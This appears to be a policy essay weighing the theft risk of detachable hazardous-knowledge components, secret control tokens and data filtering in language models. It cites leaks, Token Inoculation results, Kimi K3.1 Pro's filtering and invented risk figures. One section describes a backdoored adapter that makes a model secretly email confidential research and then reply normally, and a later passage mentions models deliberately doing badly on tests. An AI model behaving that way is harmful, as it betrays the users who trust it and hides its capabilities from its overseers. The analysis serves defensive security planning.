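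In October 2022, intruders stole source code and models from NovelAI, a company that sold AI writing and image generation, and the files soon spread through file-sharing networks. They included the main image model and several small add-on networks that changed the style of its pictures. Hobbyists quickly adapted free software to run them. Because the add-ons leaked together with the model they worked with, people could use them immediately.

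Deepfake adapters are a poor comparison for a guarded component. Their makers publish them on purpose, so the download figures don't show how often such files are stolen. The adapters are also cheap to make, and thousands exist, while a serious virology component might be the only one of its kind and few people would have any use for it. Police and intelligence services would probably try much harder to remove it than anyone has tried with deepfake adapters.

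Those differences make 15 million downloads a poor guide to how widely a hazardous component would spread. But the component would not need to spread widely to do harm. Even 50 copies of a weapons component, which would be few downloads for a deepfake adapter on a sharing site, could be a disaster.

### Adapters with hidden behaviour

Small files can also be dangerous to the people who receive them. In September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced an experiment in which a 35 MB adapter made a small language model leak confidential drug research. When a user mentioned such research, the model emailed it to an outside address and then gave a normal-looking reply. In two tests with harmless requests, it behaved properly. Training the adapter took 270 examples and about six minutes on a home graphics card.

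This was a small demonstration with a toy email tool, but approved users of a hazardous component do sensitive work, which would make them attractive targets for a tampered copy. Red Hat recommends recording who trained each adapter and on what data, signing the finished file, and loading only approved versions. It also warns against leaving on a vLLM setting, meant for developers, that lets anyone who can reach a running server add an adapter to it. A developer should sign any component it ships so that customers can check that nobody has altered it. Someone who downloads a leaked copy from a stranger would have much less reason to trust it.

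## Is a separate component riskier than the alternatives?

How risky a separate component is depends on what the developer would otherwise have built. There are four main alternatives. The developer can leave the hazardous knowledge mixed into one model and guard that model, filter the knowledge out so that no model has it, or train a separate specialist model for approved users. It can also leave the knowledge in the weights but train the model to use it only when the developer's software inserts a secret token. The table compares what a thief would get in each case.

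| Design | Thief takes the main model | Thief takes only the restricted part | Thief takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge mixed into one model | The full hazardous capability | There is no separate part | Same as the main model |
| Knowledge filtered out | Only what the model picked up from other text | Nothing, unless the developer kept the removed text | Same as the main model |
| Separate specialist model | A general model without most of the capability | A hazardous model that runs by itself | The specialist and a general model to help it |
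| Detachable component | A base without most of the capability | Nothing usable if the base is closed, nearly the full model if it is public | The full model |
| Secret control token | The full hazardous knowledge, behind a trained refusal | Nothing usable | The full capability, with no further work |

A specialist model is the only restricted part that works on its own. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes one for cybersecurity, which the lab made through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A specialist is a complete set of weights, so egress limits may protect it better than they would a component. But a specialist kept small to save money is easier to copy and runs on cheaper hardware, whereas someone who steals a component still needs enough hardware to run the whole base model.

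Training separate models may also give approved users a worse model. In tests with 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM and LoRA were better than separately trained models at predicting text on the subjects they kept.

### A secret token instead of a separate file

The control-token method, from July 2026, is called Token Inoculation. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) applied it to instruction-tuned models in two stages. They first trained each model further on 5,000 documents from the WMDP biology collection and 10,000 from Wikipedia. In the biology documents, they put a special token before every sentence that looked hazardous, which was about 40% of the sentences. A program chose them by whether their wording was closer to a list of laboratory terms or a list of clinical ones.

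They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the token just before each answer. They repeated 500 of these questions without the token and with a refusal instead of the answer, and added about 7,000 harmless examples. The model learned to answer hazardous questions after the token and to refuse them otherwise. The company's software can write the token at the start of the model's reply, where a customer's message cannot put it.

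The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, tested as a chatbot. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Hazardous biology, correct | Hazardous biology, refused | Ordinary virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Company inserts the token | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No token | 10.1 | 86.3 | 25.3 |
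| User types the token in the question | 8.2 | 88.8 | 38.0 |

In the main experiment, which used plain text instead of a chat format, the hazardous score without the token was 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing because the model refused so often. Its average on harmless subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the hazardous score to 1.9%, but it also lowered the harmless average to 47.9%. Token Inoculation is therefore much more selective, but the model still refuses a quarter of ordinary virology questions, which the public would notice.

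Lee and colleagues also asked the models to write out their answers, and had three AI judges look for practical detail that could help someone create a biological hazard. At least one judge found such detail in 45.0% of the original model's answers, 13.8% after RMU unlearning and 6.9% after Token Inoculation. On the 142 most hazardous questions, the figures were 38.7% after RMU and 8.5% after Token Inoculation. The RMU model rarely refused and usually gave a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can still contain useful detail. REX may have the same weakness because it relies on RMU for its final cleanup, although Lee and colleagues tested RMU on a different model and without any excision.

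The token is a far smaller secret than any component. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its ID fits in three bytes, so an employee could memorise it and no egress limit could stop it from leaking. But the token is useless without the weights, and customers who learn it gain nothing by typing it into a question. Lee and colleagues still advise companies to block it from all customer input.

Hiding the token does little against someone who steals the weights, because the stolen weights contain both the hazardous knowledge and the numbers that define the token. Lee and colleagues leave this attacker out of their threat model and say that an open-weight release would need additional defences. Token Inoculation therefore has benefits for a hosted service, but if the weights are stolen, it is about as risky as an ordinary mixed model.

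### How much filtering removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering leaves no restricted component to steal, but it works only if the model cannot learn the capability from the rest of its training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, shows how hard such learning can be to prevent in cybersecurity. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by early November.

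According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it expanded the later stages of training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. To limit these skills in the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, the released model solved 81.0%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new training raised the score by about 57 points with the security material and 48 points without it, so the removal prevented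 only about a sixth of the improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports third-party tests of both models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The filtered Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest range.

Moonshot started filtering too late for this to be a full test. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with more post-training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the start. Still, the result fits the view that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

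A detachable component would probably have the same problem. If Moonshot had moved the security material into a component and published the base, the base might still have solved around 81% of the tasks. The component would add about ten percentage points, and few thieves would take much risk for that. Most of the danger would be in the public base, and guarding the component could not reduce that danger. Biology may be different because it depends more on specific facts. Even there, Roland and colleagues caution that larger filtered models are better than smaller ones at the subjects removed from them, although they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

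Moonshot's comparison also required a model trained without the filtering. A developer that trains such a model to measure how well its filtering works must then delete it or guard it like any other mixed model.

### The case for routing over filtering

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives three reasons to prefer a removable part. The first is that routing tolerates imperfect labels better than filtering does, because the removable part, if it is large enough, absorbs much of what the model learns from mislabelled text. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could give them a dangerous capability.

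Nardo's second reason is that a developer can offer different combinations of knowledge from one training run. The post lists 15 kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to control, including weapons, manipulation and how the developer monitors the model.

The third is monitoring. A developer can gradually turn down a removable part and watch how the model's answers change. Nardo suggests removing a model's knowledge of its tests to see whether it has been deliberately doing badly on them.

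One commenter on Nardo's post doubts that the knowledge would stay in the designated part of the network, because corrections during training pass back through that part to earlier layers, which could learn the same material. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the network would still learn substantially more of the unwanted behaviour than one trained on filtered data. GRAM's later results on half-labelled data count against this prediction, at least in small models.

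Another critic, Sanderson, thinks leading developers will choose the method that sacrifices the least performance. In the early experiments, routing that removed more of the unwanted knowledge also did more damage to the model's other abilities, but filtering did not have this tradeoff. Sanderson concedes the difference was small, and GRAM has since come close to an ordinary model's general performance at up to 5 billion parameters. But a company selling the best model it can make might care a lot about a loss that would be negligible in a research model.

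These arguments leave out theft. Routing leaves the developer with a component to protect, so filtering has a clear advantage here if it works well and the developer deletes the removed text and keeps no unfiltered version.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Expected harm is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, for simplicity, that a thief could do equal harm with a stolen mixed model and with a component attached to its base. The designs then differ only in the chance that someone ends up with the full capability. For a separated model,

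yearly chance = chance that a thief has the base × chance that this thief also gets the component

This example uses invented numbers. A guarded mixed model has a 5% chance of being stolen each year. A component guarded no better has a 10% chance, because its small size makes it easier to steal. Good protection, with few machines and few people having access, might lower that to 1%. A public base is available to anyone, and a closed base has the same 5% chance of theft as the mixed model.

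| Design | Thief has the base | Thief also gets the component | Yearly chance of losing the full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | – | – | 5% |
| Public base, component guarded no better | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Public base, component guarded well | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Closed base, component guarded no better, separate thefts | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Closed base, one breach always takes both | 5% | 100% | 5% |

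With a public base, whether separation raises or lowers the risk depends on how well the developer guards the component. Separation doubles the risk if the protection is no better than before, and cuts it by four fifths if the protection is good. The break-even point is a 5% chance of losing the component, so separation lowers the risk only if better protection more than offsets the advantage that the smaller size gives a thief.

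A closed base helps protect a weakly guarded component, because a thief needs both files, but only if the component is kept somewhere that the same intruder can't easily reach. The 0.5% chance holds only if the two thefts are independent, which may be unrealistic when one company holds both files, since they may share a building, a network and a group of administrators. If half of the breaches that take the base also take the component, the chance is 2.5%. If all of them do, it is 5%, and the developer has made the model more complicated without making it safer from theft.

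The yearly figures also understate the risk, because thieves can keep a stolen component until the base leaks. Over ten years, a file with a 10% yearly chance of theft has a 65% chance of being stolen at least once, and one with a 5% yearly chance has a 40% chance. The chance that both are stolen at some point is 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%, compared with about 5% if both had to be stolen in the same year. The 26% is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the two files are matching versions and that whoever has one can find the other. A developer that replaces its models regularly can keep the figure much lower by deleting old bases and components when it retires them.

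Filtering has no theft risk in this example, but other risks remain. Somebody could still pay to rebuild the capability, or the filtered model could keep most of it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Both problems also affect a public base, even if its component is perfectly secure. The example also assumes that the developer would keep a mixed model closed. If the developer would otherwise publish the full model, anyone could get the capability without theft, so even a badly guarded component would be an improvement.

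### Would developers keep more than they do now?

The comparison with a mixed model assumes that the hazardous capability would exist anyway, but separation could give developers a reason to create it. A developer that now filters out advanced virology because it can't publish the knowledge safely might keep it once it can sell a virology component to approved laboratories. The base model would be no more dangerous than before, but attackers could steal the new component.

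The example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Let m be the share of developers adopting separation who would otherwise have kept the capability in a mixed model, and suppose that the rest would have filtered it out. Let c be the yearly chance of losing a component. Separation reduces the expected number of thefts only if

c < m × 5%

For a well-guarded component with a public base, c is 1%, so separation is worthwhile if more than 20% of these developers (m) would have kept a mixed model. If c is 10%, separation increases the number of thefts even if all of them would have kept one.

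Leading closed developers would probably reduce their risk overall by using a separate component, because their usual safeguards leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. A component is more worrying for companies that publish their weights, because some of them already try to remove hazardous material. If Moonshot had kept its security data in a component, it would have had a new target to guard, and its base model would still have been good at hacking.

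There is little evidence for or against this prediction because no developer is known to sell access to a component. A company that earns money from a component also has a reason to improve it with better data and more training, which could make it more valuable to steal over time. The company, or whoever buys the business, has to keep paying for security even if the product fails, whereas a company that filtered the hazardous data out of training has no component to protect.

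The main reply is that defenders need these capabilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's view that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't check the in-house test Moonshot cites to reassure people that its model remains behind the best closed ones at hacking. Moonshot's argument also supports wide access, and a component that only a few approved users can reach would help far fewer of these organisations.

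Lee and colleagues offer a different reason to keep hazardous knowledge. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous part of their fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, the models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, though the relationship was only moderate. Filtering might therefore make a model's refusals less accurate. That would matter for a hosted model, but much less for a published one, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

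The defenders' argument seems strongest in cybersecurity. Many organisations have software to fix, attackers already have capable models, and a defender who finds a flaw first can often close it within days. In biology, fewer organisations need the most hazardous knowledge, and vaccines take much longer to reach people than software patches do. A developer could reasonably keep a cybersecurity component but filter out the most dangerous virology, unless a laboratory can explain what it needs and why existing tools are not enough.
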